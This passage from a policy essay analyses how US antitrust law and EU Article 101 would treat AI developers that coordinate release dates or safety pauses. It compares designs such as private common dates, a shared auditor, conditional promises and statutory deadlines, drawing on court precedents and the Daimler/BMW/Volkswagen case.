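Other antitrust experts think existing law leaves enough room for cooperation. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), an expert panel considered how the law should treat competitors that coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance would help. One thought the rule of reason could "handle the current need for legitimate cooperation". Another suggested working through a standard-setting organisation.

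Several respondents recommended a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a company's plan. One stressed that the answer would have to be prompt. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department promised to answer urgent requests within seven days.

The same respondent warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In 1980, for example, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name its experts or say how many gave each answer, so their responses are better evidence of the arguments than of how widely experts accept them.

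Felstead and these experts may each be right about different parts of a release agreement. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to a restriction that companies reasonably need for a legitimate joint project. Suppose developers A and B run a shared three-week safety test and agree not to release any system until it has finished the test. They could argue that the test would be useless without the wait. It would be harder to defend an agreement to hold every system until 1 March, even those that passed the test in January.

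### How exposure depends on the design

The risks below are for the United States and are rough judgements, since no court has ruled on an AI release tie.

| Design | What could prove an agreement between rivals | Legal risk | Likely strength of the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private common date | The agreement itself | High | Strong if the parties can verify and punish |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | Contracts that depend on rivals' results or participation | Medium to high | Fairly strong |
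| Unilateral conditional promises | Public offers, replies and matching conduct | Low to medium | Weak |
| Date set by statute or regulator | Nothing, if each company is only obeying the law | Low if the order is binding and lawful | Strong wherever the law applies |

#### One auditor

Alaga and Schuett proposed several versions of coordinated pausing, including one with a common auditor. Felstead considers this version easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

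Signing separate contracts would not necessarily protect developers from section 1. In the 1930s, a Texas cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, listing all of them as recipients, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on later showings of their films. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy in 1939, although there was no direct evidence that the distributors had agreed with one another. AI developers would face a similar problem if they knew that each contract depended on the others. If the auditor tested each system independently and released it as soon as it passed, the legal risk would fall, but the contracts would no longer tie the release dates together.

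#### Conditional promises

A developer takes little antitrust risk by announcing that it will delay a release until 1 March whatever its rivals do, but if it promises to wait only as long as they do too, it may be inviting them to agree. Anthropic came close to such a promise when it said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

The FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2004, the coupon publisher Valassis told investors on a public call that it would stop trying to gain market share if its main rival did not pursue Valassis's customers. The FTC brought a case based on the call, and Valassis settled in 2006. That invitation concerned prices, and the agency might view one about safety differently. Still, offering to delay a release only if rivals do the same reassures a developer about waiting but increases its legal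 exposure.

#### A date set by law

Felstead sees a statute as the cleanest solution because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. Informal approval from officials gives much less protection. In a 1940 case about petrol prices, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their programme, but the Supreme Court held that this did not make it legal. Developers therefore could not assume that the government's voluntary framework for early access would protect a private agreement on release dates.

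A state might also be able to set a release date. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a programme that California had created and supervised, which made raisin growers hand over most of their crop to a committee that controlled its sale. If a state only encouraged AI developers to agree on a date among themselves, that would probably not protect them from antitrust liability.

A tie window is simpler when a government buyer creates it, because the buyer is making its own purchasing decision and the developers do not have to agree on anything.

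### How EU law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". It also covers looser coordination, known as concerted practices. Under a trigger with a grace period, developers would tell their rivals when a system was ready, and this exchange of information could itself raise concerns. They could reduce the risk by notifying a regulator or auditor instead.

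In 2021 the Commission applied the rule to Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen without alleging that they had fixed prices. The carmakers had agreed on tank sizes for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust and on how far a car should travel between refills. The Commission concluded that they had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the agreement.

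EU law also offers a defence that the US per se rule does not. Even a serious restriction can be legal if the companies prove that it:

- improves products or promotes technical or economic progress;
- gives consumers a fair share of the benefit;
- restricts competition no more than necessary;
- leaves substantial competition in the market.

A short release tie could satisfy the last condition, because developers would still compete on capability and price. Developers would find it harder to prove that the extra testing benefited consumers enough, or that each of them could not have done it alone. Counting benefits to people outside the market would also be difficult. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, companies can count the wider social benefits of a sustainability agreement when their customers largely belong to the group that benefits. Developers could argue by analogy that their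 customers share in the protection from an AI disaster, but the guidelines do not guarantee that this argument would succeed.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. Private plaintiffs in the EU can recover their losses but not the treble damages available in the United States. An American company can be liable under EU law if its agreement affects European customers, so developers that wanted a single worldwide release date would need a plan that was legal in both the EU and the United States.
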